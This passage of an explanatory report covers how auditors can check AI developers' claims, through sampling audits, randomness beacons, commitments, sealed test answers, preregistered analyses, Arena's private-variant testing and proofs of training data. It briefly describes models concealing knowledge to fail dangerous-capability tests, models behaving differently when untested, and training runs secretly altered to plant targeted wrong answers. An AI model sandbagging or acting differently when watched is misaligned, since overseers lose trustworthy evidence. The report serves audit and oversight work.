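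Repeated audits can make up for small samples. If each audit has probability P of catching the same kind of cheating, m independent audits catch it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − P)^m. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) applies this to a service that proves it ran the language model it advertises. The method splits the model's computation into chunks, commits to the values passed between them, and proves only some of the chunks. In the largest test, on a model with 70 billion parameters, the random draw covered 3 of 161 chunks, so a single false chunk had a 1.9 percent chance of being caught. At that rate, a 50 percent chance of detection takes 37 audits, and a 95 percent chance takes 160.

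This helps only against cheating that the provider repeats. If the provider falsifies one answer and nobody audits that answer again, it faces only one draw. Lim and Yong also warn against counting one draw several times. Their system can pack 12 requests into one proof, but all 12 share a single random sample, so they give the auditor only one chance to catch the provider.

### Drawing more heavily where errors matter

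A uniform draw selects mostly ordinary records. In stratified sampling, the auditor sorts the records into groups, called strata, and draws a set number from each. Suppose 100 of the lab's 1,000 transcripts concern biological weapons, and five of those have wrong scores. Twenty uniform draws have just under a 10 percent chance of catching at least one of the five. If the auditor instead draws 15 transcripts from the weapons group and five from the rest, the chance rises to 56 percent. But if the five wrong scores are among the other 900 transcripts, the chance with this split is under 3 percent.

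A lab that knows the split in advance can put its errors in the thinly sampled group. It can also influence the sorting if the auditor relies on labels or measurements that the lab supplies. Xia and colleagues tested this kind of sorting on 200-step training runs, tampering with five steps in each. They ranked the steps by how unusual the trainer's reported measurements looked and drew most of the sample from the top 15 percent. For one kind of tampering, 19 draws gave a 90 percent chance of hitting a bad step, compared with 74 for uniform sampling. For another kind, the stratified method needed 92 draws in two runs out of three. It also needed 92 when the researchers replaced the measurements at the bad steps with unremarkable ones.

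Where it can, the auditor should therefore sort records into strata using information the lab did not write, and keep enough uniform draws to give every record a reasonable chance of selection. It can add records that look suspicious or that a whistleblower has flagged, but it should report those separately, because they are weak evidence of the error rate in the rest. An estimate of the overall error rate must weight each stratum by its share of all the records. Otherwise the 100 weapons transcripts would dominate a figure meant to describe all 1,000.

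### When a modest chance of detection is enough

An audit can discourage cheating without being likely to catch it, provided that getting caught is expensive. Suppose a cheat gains G if the audit misses it and loses L if the audit catches it. Its expected gain is (1 − P)G − PL, which is negative when

L / G > (1 − P) / P

For the 200-record example, Xia and colleagues calculate that to deter fraud, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain if one record is bad, 3.38 times if five are, and 1.45 times if ten are. The largest frauds are therefore the easiest to deter, unless the gain grows faster than the chance of detection. At the 0.25 percent chance in the poisoning example, the penalty would have to exceed 399 times the gain. Even that would not deter an outside poisoner, because the penalty would fall on the lab.

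Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, use a fuller condition for a company that trains a model for a customer. It adds the fee for the work (R), the cost that the company saves by cheating (S), its private benefit if the cheating succeeds (V) and the chance that the audit wrongly rejects honest work (f). Honest work pays better when

(P − f)(R + L) > S + (1 − P)V

Suppose the fee is 100, cheating saves 40 and brings a private benefit of 50, and the audit catches cheating 25 percent of the time and rejects honest work 0.5 percent of the time. To deter cheating, the penalty has to exceed about 216, a little over twice the fee. If the private benefit is 1,000, the penalty has to exceed about 3,120. If the audit rejects honest work as often as dishonest work, no penalty is large enough, because honesty no longer lowers the risk of paying it.

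For an AI developer, the private benefit of cheating could be an earlier release or a large deal, and may far exceed any contractual fine. Raising the fine beyond what the company can pay adds no deterrence. The model also assumes that the cheat weighs the penalty against the benefit rationally and that somebody collects the penalty. Xia and colleagues did not implement penalties or measure whether they deter anyone. The penalty also has to apply when a developer refuses to open a record, or L will be zero in the cases that matter.

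### Dice, beacons and private choices

All these figures assume that the lab could not predict the draw. Colorado's election officials meet this condition by rolling ten-sided dice at a public meeting. Dice are easy to understand, and people in the room do not need to trust a computer. Everyone else has to rely on witnesses or a recording, and holding a meeting for every audit would be slow if audits were frequent.

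Public randomness is also available online from randomness beacons, which are services that publish a fresh random value at regular intervals and keep the old values available. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a design that issues a signed, time-stamped value about once a minute. One of the project's goals is to prevent auditors from biasing a selection or being accused of it, and to prevent the audited party from knowing the selection in advance.

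A user of a beacon has to trust whoever runs it. Another beacon, drand, spreads that trust over a network of servers, more than half of which must contribute to each value. According to drand's *Security Model*, an attacker who controls fewer servers than this threshold cannot work out future values. One who reaches the threshold can compute all of them but cannot change any. An attacker who can predict the values can cheat in an audit without changing them.

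An auditor can rely less on any one operator by combining two beacons. NIST's *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, a draft technical standard, describes a procedure in which each beacon publishes the hash of a secret value in one round and reveals the value in the next. The user then hashes the values from both beacons together. A dishonest operator has to commit to its secret before it learns the other one, so the result stays unpredictable as long as one beacon is honest.

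The simplest method is for the auditor to draw the challenge at random and tell nobody what it is until the lab has committed. This gives the auditor good evidence, but other people have to trust that it didn't warn the lab or pick harmless records. Lim and Yong point out that anyone who checks the audit later would also need authenticated evidence of the exchange, including when it took place.

An auditor could combine a secret random number of its own with a beacon value. It would commit to its number before the lab commits to its records, wait for the beacon value, and hash the two together to select the sample. To predict the draw, the lab would need both a leak from the auditor and advance knowledge of the beacon value. The auditor could not steer the draw, because it fixed its number before the beacon value existed.

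### Choosing the beacon round in advance

A beacon publishes many values, so someone has to decide which one will determine the sample. drand (2023) launched a network that publishes a value every three seconds, or 28,800 a day. Suppose a sample is large enough to catch at least one bad record 99.9 percent of the time. About 29 of the day's values would still produce a sample with no bad records, and a lab that could choose the value afterwards would choose one of those. A hostile auditor could just as easily search for a value that selects the most embarrassing records.

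NIST's remedy is to specify in advance exactly how the value will be used. In its example, an audit of polling places, the organiser names the beacon and the exact round, lists the polling places, and states how many to select. The organiser also fixes the program that turns the random value into a selection, says what will happen if the beacon fails to publish on time, and then publishes a hash of the program and the plan. If an organiser has not published its plan beforehand, NIST recommends using the value issued at noon UTC, so that nobody can suspect the organiser of trying values from many times of day.

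The plan should set a rule for failures in advance, because if the lab or the auditor could decide what to do after one, they could use it to get a second draw. The rule might be that if the chosen round is missing, the next published round replaces it.

The chosen beacon round must also come after the commitment, or the lab could compute the sample first and correct only the sampled records. The commitment needs its own independent date because, as Lim and Yong note, a time stamp on the beacon value proves only when the beacon published it.

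Values are published every three seconds, so small differences between clocks could make it unclear whether the lab committed first. drand advises users to identify values by round number instead of by time, partly because someone who can observe traffic between the servers may learn a value slightly before everyone else. An attacker who disables enough servers could also see a value first and delay its release. The lab's deadline should therefore be a fixed time well before the round is due. A gap of an hour makes almost no difference to an audit of stored records.

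### Why one audit needs one commitment

Fixing the round does not help if the lab can submit several commitments and decide later which one to use. For the lab with 50 wrong scores among 1,000, whose auditor opens 20, one commitment has about a 35 percent chance of escaping detection. If the lab registers five versions before the deadline, and the sample for each depends on both the beacon value and that version's root, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.645^5, or about 89 percent. With ten versions, it is almost 99 percent.

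Using the same record numbers for every version does not solve the problem, because the lab could place its wrong scores in a different part of each version, wait for the draw, and present a version whose drawn records are all correct.

Lim and Yong conclude that the limit must apply to the thing being audited, not just to each submission. A service should accept one commitment per request, reject duplicates, and tie any retry to the original. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a request might be one named evaluation of one model version, so that a lab could not escape an unlucky draw by starting again under another name.

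Labs make honest mistakes, such as uploading an incomplete file. They can correct these mistakes freely until the deadline, as long as the log keeps the earlier version and everyone can see which version is final. After the draw, a correction should count as a failed check or lead to a larger sample. The auditor can then decide whether the mistake was innocent without giving the lab another chance to pass.

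### When the commitment can supply its own challenge

When waiting for a beacon is inconvenient, the parties can hash the commitment itself and use the result to select the records. This common technique, called the Fiat–Shamir method, needs no outside source of randomness, and anyone can repeat the calculation years later to confirm that the sample was correct.

The lab can also do the calculation before it publishes anything, so it can prepare different versions in private and publish the first one whose sample misses the bad records. If each sample misses them with probability q, the lab needs 1/q attempts on average, which is fewer than three for the lab with 50 wrong scores.

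Lim and Yong measured about 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on a laptop with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. At that speed, a sample of 299 records with a 95 percent chance of detection would delay a cheat by about a quarter of a second. For their 70-billion-parameter test, which used three random chunks, they calculate that a cheat would need only 1.02 attempts on average. A cheat loses this advantage if the challenge comes from outside, after the single accepted commitment, and the chance of escape returns to q.

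A challenge computed from the commitment is acceptable when q is so small that no lab could make 1/q attempts. Many cryptographic proofs meet this condition. In the locked-box protocol with 100 links, the prescribed 10,000 rounds leave a cheat with about a 2 in 10^44 chance of escaping detection. An audit by sampling rarely comes close to meeting the condition. If 1 percent of a very large set of records is bad, the auditor would have to open about 8,800 records to reduce q to 2^−128, a common standard in cryptography. That is nearly 30 times as many as the auditor would need to open with a beacon.

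The method could also work with a larger q if each attempt cost more than q times what the lab stands to gain, because the expected cost of 1/q attempts would then exceed the gain. But the cost of an attempt is only that of the cheapest change that produces a new commitment. Training a model may cost millions of dollars, but hashing a different version of its records costs almost nothing. For samples of a few dozen or a few hundred records, the challenge should therefore come from outside the lab.

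## How can evaluation results be protected from tuning and selective reporting?

A developer that sees the challenge (the auditor's test questions) early can tune its model to it. Even a developer that never sees the questions can run the test many times and report only the best score. The test writer can also distort the result by revising the answer key after reading the models' answers. To prevent all of this, the parties have to fix the model, the questions and their answers, and the analysis plan in advance.

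### Passing one test and being accurate

A company that wants to keep its model private can give the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For example, the proof could show that the committed model gets at least 95 percent of a particular 1,000 items right. But the auditor wants to know how well the model will do in use, which this proof doesn't establish.

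Luck and colleagues formally distinguish between passing on one dataset and having a property across a distribution, which is the whole population of cases from which the dataset's items come. A model passes on a dataset if it meets the standard on the items in it. It has the property across the distribution if it would also pass on a newly drawn dataset with more than a stated probability. Even if the cryptography is sound, the proof covers only the dataset named in it.

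This is how a model in their experiments could score over 99 percent on the audit set and under 30 percent on fresh data. Keeping part of the audit set secret would not reliably prevent this, because large gaps between the two scores also appeared when the company knew only a fraction of the set. The gap was smaller in a preliminary test on neural networks, which averaged 89 percent on the audit set and 70 percent on other data.

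Luck and colleagues reviewed nine schemes and judge three to be vulnerable as designed. They judge three more to be vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, an option suggested in the papers describing those schemes. The remaining three resist the problem, and two of these keep checking the model while customers use it, so they do not depend on a single test beforehand.

In the third resistant scheme, which Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed in 2022, the company commits to its model, the client commits to a test set, and both pay a deposit before the client reveals the test set. The company must then prove that the committed model reaches the promised accuracy, or it loses its deposit. Because both sides commit first, neither can adapt its choice to the other's.

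### Commit, sample, prove

The secure template of Luck and colleagues has three steps:

1. The company commits to its model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws n items at random from the population of interest, independently of one another and of the model, and sends them to the company.
3. The company proves in zero knowledge that the model behind the commitment meets the standard on those items.

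A sample's error rate can differ from the true rate by chance, so the template includes a margin, δ. An auditor who wants an error rate of at most t accepts the model if its error rate on the sample is at most t + δ, and concludes that the true error rate is at most t + 2δ. For a sample of size n, a model whose true error rate is at most t fails with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nδ²), and the same bound applies to the probability that a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ passes.

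With 10,000 items and a margin of 2 percentage points, both probabilities are below 0.1 percent. An auditor who wants an error rate of at most 5 percent would then accept up to 7 percent on the sample, and could conclude only that the true rate is at most 9 percent. With 40,000 items, a margin of 1 point gives the same confidence, and the auditor could conclude that the true rate is at most 7 percent. Proving the result for more items also takes more computation. An auditor who is allowed to run the committed model can skip the proof and count the errors.

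The reasoning behind these figures also shows what an ordinary test score is worth. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent results is likely to stray from the true average. For n items, the chance that a model's score exceeds its true rate by ε or more is at most

e^(−2nε²)

Suppose a committed model gets 97 percent of 1,000 fresh items right. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 0.039. The auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at least about 93 percent. Halving the margin would take four times as many items. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it works for any true rate. An exact calculation for right-or-wrong answers raises the lower bound to about 96 percent.

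Like the rule of three, both bounds hold only for cases similar to those sampled, and only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

Some useful properties do not fit the template. One of the nine schemes certifies that a company trained its model with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to limit what the model can reveal about any one person's data. That guarantee depends on the training data, which the company chooses, so the auditor has no fresh test set to draw. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record so that the company could prove where its data came from, but they leave designing such a system to future work.

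### Why an audit set wears out

The company usually sees the questions during the audit, so it can tune its next model to them. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses a public dataset or reuses one that the company has largely seen.

An audit set also becomes less reliable with reuse when the company learns only the results, though more slowly. Suppose a company commits to 20 versions of a model, the auditor tests them all on the same 1,000 questions, and the company puts forward one that scored 97 percent. Any of the 20 could have scored well by luck, so the auditor must divide the permitted 5 percent risk of error among them. The margin of error becomes √(ln 400 / 2,000), or about 0.055, so the auditor can conclude only that the model's true rate is at least about 91.5 percent.

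The loss is greater if each result guides the next version. If the auditor says only "pass" or "fail", there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on, for a total of 1,023 versions that the developer might have submitted over ten rounds. Allowing for all of them, a score of 97 percent supports a true rate of at least about 90 percent. If the auditor announces the exact score, there are 1,001 possible results per round, and this bound falls to about 79 percent after ten rounds. These are worst cases, and most developers would learn much less from a score. But an auditor who plans to reuse a test set should reveal as little as possible about each result.

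Luck and colleagues list three alternatives, all of which have drawbacks: collecting fresh data for every audit, using cryptography to hide the questions even while the model answers them, and auditing continuously on users' own requests. Collecting fresh data is the simplest, but it takes a lot of expert time for difficult subjects.

### Sealing the answers

A commitment to the model does not stop the author of a test from changing the answers later. The author can prevent suspicion of this by sealing the answers before any model attempts the questions.

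In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Each question came from a mathematician who had already solved it with a proof of about five pages or less. The group posted the encrypted answers online and announced that it would release them about a week later, on 13 February. An encrypted file works as a commitment as long as nobody can decrypt it into two different texts.

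Sealing the answers kept them from models that could search the web and let readers check that the answers were older than the attempts. But Abouzaid and colleagues specified no formal grading scheme, and a question may have several valid proofs, so an expert has to judge each attempt. A grader could be generous or harsh without changing the sealed file. Sealed answers determine the grade only when each question has one correct answer that anyone can compare with an attempt.

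The questions were also less secret than the answers, because the group had tried about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI to see which ones the models could handle. They switched off the setting that lets the companies train on their chats, but noted that Google still keeps chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

First Proof placed no binding requirements on the people who attempted its problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten problems and adds that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Castelvecchi (2026) explains in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the First Proof team did not officially verify the February results, and that nobody could independently check that the AI systems had worked without human help. Participants could have published a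 hash of their full transcripts before the answers came out. That would have shown that their attempts came first, but not that the model had worked alone.

For a second batch of ten problems, the organisers admitted only publicly available models and ran the systems themselves, and 30 mathematicians checked the answers. The results came out in June 2026. The best of the four systems, from ETH Zurich, solved six problems. Scores like this go out of date within months, but the procedure is a clear improvement because participants could no longer choose which attempts to report.

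Ten questions are a small sample, though. Even if they were drawn at random from the questions mathematicians work on, six correct answers would show with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate was above about 30 percent. An unpublished question may also resemble a published one. According to Castelvecchi, several models solved one problem by adapting a human solution to a similar one. Each batch can be used only once, and Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce a few such questions a year.

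### Checking answers that nobody should publish

Sealed answers are also useful when the answers themselves are dangerous. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) is an early proposal for letting developers test a model's knowledge of subjects such as bioterrorism without publishing an answer key that would help a terrorist.

In this scheme, experts write questions and hash the correct answers. An auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, and each expert hashes their own answers the same way. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match, so it can check for consensus without learning the answers. It then publishes the questions with the hashed answers. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes the replies, and counts how many match the published hashes.

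Since the hashes match only if the answers are identical, the answer has to be unambiguous, such as the standard name of a chemical. It also has to be obscure, or anyone could find it by guessing. To slow guessing down, Bricman uses a hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. But if the answer is on a list of 10,000 names, one core could try them all in a week, and a thousand cores in ten minutes.

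A secret salt would stop attackers from guessing the hashed answers, but it would also stop honest developers from checking their models' answers. Bricman instead adds the question to the answer before hashing. Because the question is public, attackers can still guess, but they can't prepare one table of hashes and use it on every question. A language model could help them by suggesting the most likely answers to try first. The scheme aims to deter guessing by making it take more computation, not to make it impossible.

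The scheme also doesn't ensure that a model's score reflects its knowledge. Bricman acknowledges that a model could conceal its knowledge. A developer wants a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge and can read the questions in advance, so it could train its model to fail those questions while leaving its knowledge of the subject otherwise intact. Hashing keeps the dangerous answers from the public, but the auditor still needs fresh questions and a model that the developer has already committed to.

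### Testing 27 variants and publishing one

Even when the questions are fresh, a developer can improve its score by testing many versions and hiding most of the results. The best-documented case involves Arena, a leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A user enters a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena then uses a statistical method to turn the votes into a score for each model.

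Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests and found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased variants and could choose which score to make public. By their count, Meta tested 27 private variants and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

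Each variant's score reflects both its real quality and some luck, since different voters would have given a slightly different result. The highest-scoring variant was probably luckier than average, so its score is too high on average even if every vote is honest. The size of the effect is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports inconsistent figures. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

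They also tried it on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores the researchers chose themselves, and that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. It also said that any developer may test as many variants as the system has room for. It estimated that choosing among 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage fades to zero as new votes come in.

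Arena is right that the 17-point difference between the identical copies is ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. But a developer that picks its highest score benefits from this noise. If 27 identical models had margins of that size, the top one would score a little over 20 points too high on average. With more votes, both the margins and this gain would be smaller. The simulated figures look too high as estimates of luck alone, but the real effect is still large enough to move a model past several competitors.

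Some of the gain is real, because testing helps the developer find the best variant when variants differ in quality. Arena considers this a good thing. If the developer first settles on one variant and the leaderboard then counts only later votes for it, the score keeps the real improvement but not the gain from chance. The template of Luck and colleagues follows the same order, with the developer fixing the model before anyone draws the sample.

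The operators have moved some way towards this. In May 2025, LMArena began marking a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the rule applied to every model previously tested in private, but it now required only "enough" fresh votes rather than a set number.

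Singh and colleagues asked the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets a developer test multiple variants, and Arena reports their results only to that developer. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a published model was the only one tested or the best of 50.

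The model people can use may also differ from the one that earned the score. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. For models that appear on the leaderboard before release, Arena now requires the developer to confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and removes the model if it finds a difference. A commitment to the tested model would give stronger evidence than this written promise, and if the model's weights are public, anyone could hash the released files and compare the result with the commitment. The commitment would also have to cover the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), the settings and any tools, because changing these can change the answers.

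### Fixing the analysis in advance

When a lab runs its own safety evaluations, no new votes come in to correct a lucky score. Suppose the lab says it will release a model only if the model complies with at most 3 percent of harmful requests, and the model's true rate is 4 percent. In one test on 1,000 fresh requests, the model has about a 6 percent chance of passing by luck. If the lab can run ten such tests and report the best, the chance rises to about 45 percent. The lab would then be reporting an accurate test score but wrongly concluding that the model meets the limit.

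The lab can prevent tuning and selective reporting by committing to an analysis plan before the test. The plan needs to specify the metric and scoring rule, the threshold, how many variants the lab will test, and how many times it will run each one. It should also specify how the lab will combine the runs, because the average of five runs and the worst of five can lead to different decisions, and a lab that waits to see the scores can choose whichever suits it. The plan should also include rules for excluding runs that crash or time out, since a lab that decides afterwards can drop the failures that hurt its score.

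The plan should also set limits on time and computing power. A model that fails to carry out a cyberattack in ten attempts may succeed at least once in a thousand. A developer therefore has a reason to stop early if it wants a reassuring result, or to keep going if it wants to advertise the model's abilities.

PRML is a small open-source project for making such commitments. Its author explains on Manifund, a site where projects seek funding, that an evaluator starts by recording nine fields in a file before a run. These include the metric, threshold, dataset and seed (the starting number for the run's random choices). The software hashes the file with SHA-256, and an independent authority adds a time stamp. Anyone can later use the software to check whether the file has changed and whether the result met the threshold.

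The PRML paper claims only that the method proves the evaluator set the threshold by a certain time, not that the result is correct. PRML also cannot yet tie the file to the run that produced the result. An evaluator could run the test first, choose a threshold that the model passes, register it, and then report the result as if the test had come later. Public randomness could partly solve this problem. If the evaluator registers a plan to use a later beacon value to select questions from a large pool, a run on exactly those questions cannot have come before the plan. The evaluator could still have practised on the rest of the pool, so this works best with questions that the developer has not seen.

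As of late August 2026, PRML had no outside funding and no paid pilot. It works with several evaluation tools, including the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, but that doesn't mean anyone relies on it. Its author says the project will go into maintenance mode unless, by 1 February 2027, someone requires a PRML receipt before accepting an evaluation, pays for work that uses PRML, or builds it into an evaluation framework as an option. The author had earlier published a different set of conditions with a deadline of 1 December 2026, and publicly recorded the change.

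It is easier to show that dated plans are needed than that there is demand for them. The author read all 29 published case studies from a Singapore government-backed testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the pass/fail rule in only three. The Manifund page also cites a study of 635 benchmarks, none of which had the preregistration field filled in.

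One assurance firm told the author that it already fixes the criteria in its assessment plans before testing. An auditor that wrote the plan, or has held a dated copy since before the test, learns nothing new from a cryptographic receipt. The receipt is more useful to a regulator or customer who was not involved and would otherwise have to trust both the lab and the auditor about when they agreed on the threshold.

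## Can a lab show what data a model was trained on, and how?

An auditor can write new test questions after a lab commits to a model, but cannot change the training data, which the lab chose months earlier. Outsiders have only the lab's account of what data it used. The EU and California now require developers to publish such an account, but neither requires evidence that it matches the training run.

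### What developers have to declare

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including large language models, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the six-page template for this summary. The provider identifies itself and its model, names the types of data it used, and lists its sources under headings such as public datasets, private datasets, web scraping, user data and synthetic data. It also explains how it handled limits on text and data mining and how it removed illegal content. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the provider must also list the websites that supplied the most data. Licensed data need less detail, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

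The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, a date the EU kept when it amended the Act that year, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. Few providers complied before then. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five summaries, none from a major provider.

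Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater. But WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the Commission will not audit the content itself. It can act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of independent experts. The AI Office can easily see when a provider leaves a section blank, but it would learn of a false entry only if somebody had other evidence.

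California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 to post a high-level summary of their training data on their own websites. The first deadline was 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics the summary must cover, including who owns the datasets, how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, whether it paid for them, and whether they include personal information or other people's intellectual property. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition to enforce it.

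The resulting summaries are broad. OpenAI's summary lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the start of collection as around 2018. An illustrator could not tell from the summary whether OpenAI had trained on a particular drawing.

The developer xAI has asked the courts to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing the company for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

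A copyright case against Meta illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to test a developer's declaration of its training data. Meta disclosed that it had trained on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge told Meta's lawyer that such a low number "seems rather fanciful". A list of several hundred issues would have attracted less suspicion, but it could have been just as incomplete.

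### What a dataset commitment can show

A lab could make its declaration easier to check by committing to the dataset. It would put the documents in a Merkle tree and publish the root with the summary. It could then show that any one document is in the declared set by revealing that document and a short list of hashes, 30 for a set of a billion documents.

Commit-before-challenge audits work well when a lab wants to show that its dataset contains something, such as a particular collection of safety examples. They also work for claims about proportions. If a lab says that 40 percent of its documents come from licensed sources, an auditor could draw 1,000 documents at random, ask for the licences, and estimate the share to within about three percentage points.

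Matching documents is hard because a hash matches only an identical file. A newspaper that wants to know whether a lab used one of its articles has the original web page, but the lab has probably stripped out the menus and advertisements. The lab would also have to commit to its cleaning program, so that an auditor could clean the newspaper's page in the same way before comparing hashes.

Showing that a file is absent is harder still. The lab could sort its documents by hash, then open the two neighbouring entries between which the file's hash would fall. An auditor would first need to know that the whole list is sorted, since a lab could otherwise hide the file elsewhere in it. The proof would also cover only that exact file, not a copy with one extra space.

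A list of hashes cannot establish a lab's claim that it used no pirated books, or no instructions for making nerve agents, because the claim covers every document of that kind. Somebody has to examine every document in the training data, or run a program that does, because a random sample would probably miss a small number of bad ones.

Even a perfect search of the declared dataset would not show what the model was trained on. The lab could commit to a clean dataset, pass every check on it, and then add other material during training or skip part of what it declared. The root fixes the contents of the dataset, but an auditor needs separate evidence that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, came from training on that dataset.

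That evidence has to come from the training run itself, because testing the finished model does not provide it. Su and colleagues secretly altered parts of a 10,000-step training run so that a model would give a chosen wrong answer to ten chosen inputs. All ten manipulations worked in both an image classifier and a language model. The image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.14 to 93.06 percent, and the language model's rose by 0.024 percentage points, so a customer who tested only the returned model would have noticed nothing.

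### From checkpoints to training transcripts

At each step of training, the computer takes a batch of data, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors, and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. The list of these effects is called the gradient. Labs routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they can resume after a breakdown.

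Jia and colleagues introduced Proof-of-Learning in 2021 to settle who owns a model. The claimant hands over the data and the checkpoints saved during training as evidence, and a verifier retrains the model from selected checkpoints to see whether it arrives close to the next one. Other researchers soon found ways to forge records that passed early schemes like this one.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that checking training data is harder than checking ownership. Proof-of-Learning, which checks ownership, only has to resist cheats who use less computation than the original training took. A lab that wants to hide its data has already done the training, and may be willing to use much more computation to produce a false record.

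Earlier in 2023, Shavit proposed a wider system for enforcing rules on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights they were working on, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with the developer's training record. Choi and colleagues note that Shavit defined the problem of verifying such a record but did not solve it.

The proposal by Choi and colleagues starts with a training transcript, which consists of the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier could in principle repeat the whole run, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited. Choi and colleagues therefore look for tests that need less computation, and reserve retraining for segments that look suspicious.

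One tool prevents a lab from inventing a convenient dataset after training. The lab hashes every document, joins the hashes, adds a 32-bit number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the documents. Changing one bit of any document produces a different seed and an unrelated order. If the checkpoints fit the declared order much better than a random one, the lab must have fixed the dataset before training.

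The challenge in this scheme comes from the dataset itself, as in the Fiat–Shamir method, but repeated attempts help a forger much less here than they would with a small audit sample. A forged dataset has to produce an order that fits a training run that has already taken place. The lab's 32-bit number allows about 4.3 billion possible orders for each dataset, but if the dataset is large, even that many attempts are extremely unlikely to produce a match.

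### Checking what the model has just learned

Another test in the same paper uses the fact that models briefly overfit to what they have just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this with the model's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts a text better. For each document d and checkpoint W, they calculate

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

If the model has an average loss of 3.2 on held-out documents and 3.0 on a document from the latest segment, M for that document is 0.2. In an honest run, M is highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document and then gradually declines, a pattern that an invented checkpoint lacks.

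The test can also put an upper limit on the share of the declared data that the lab skipped. The verifier calculates how much M rose between two checkpoints, both for the segment of documents that the lab says it used in between and for held-out documents. The verifier then finds the cut-off below which 10 percent of the held-out documents fall. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so if the lab skipped a share κ of the segment, at least κ × 10 percent of the segment's documents should fall below that cut-off. A verifier who finds 2 percent of them there can estimate that the lab skipped at most 20 percent of the segment.

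Choi and colleagues tested these methods mainly on GPT-2, which they trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Using only 1 percent of the data, the tests detected invented checkpoints and distinguished honestly reported segments from ones where the lab had skipped even a small share of the documents. The memorisation pattern was clearer in larger models, the largest of which had 1 billion parameters, but it weakened near the end of training.

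Running the new tests on 1 percent of the data takes about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, assuming that running a model takes a third as much computation as training it. This estimate excludes the computation needed to retrain any segments.

Retraining is necessary to catch a lab that trained on extra data, because the verifier does not have the undeclared documents and so cannot use the memorisation test to measure the loss on them. When Choi and colleagues added 5 percent of undeclared code to one segment of web text, retraining that segment revealed the difference. The method would still miss a modest addition confined to a few segments. Choi and colleagues therefore say that it cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

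The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The lab cannot hash those attempts in advance, since the model produces them during training. This is a serious gap because developers of current language models rely heavily on reinforcement learning after the initial training on text.

### Why honest reruns disagree

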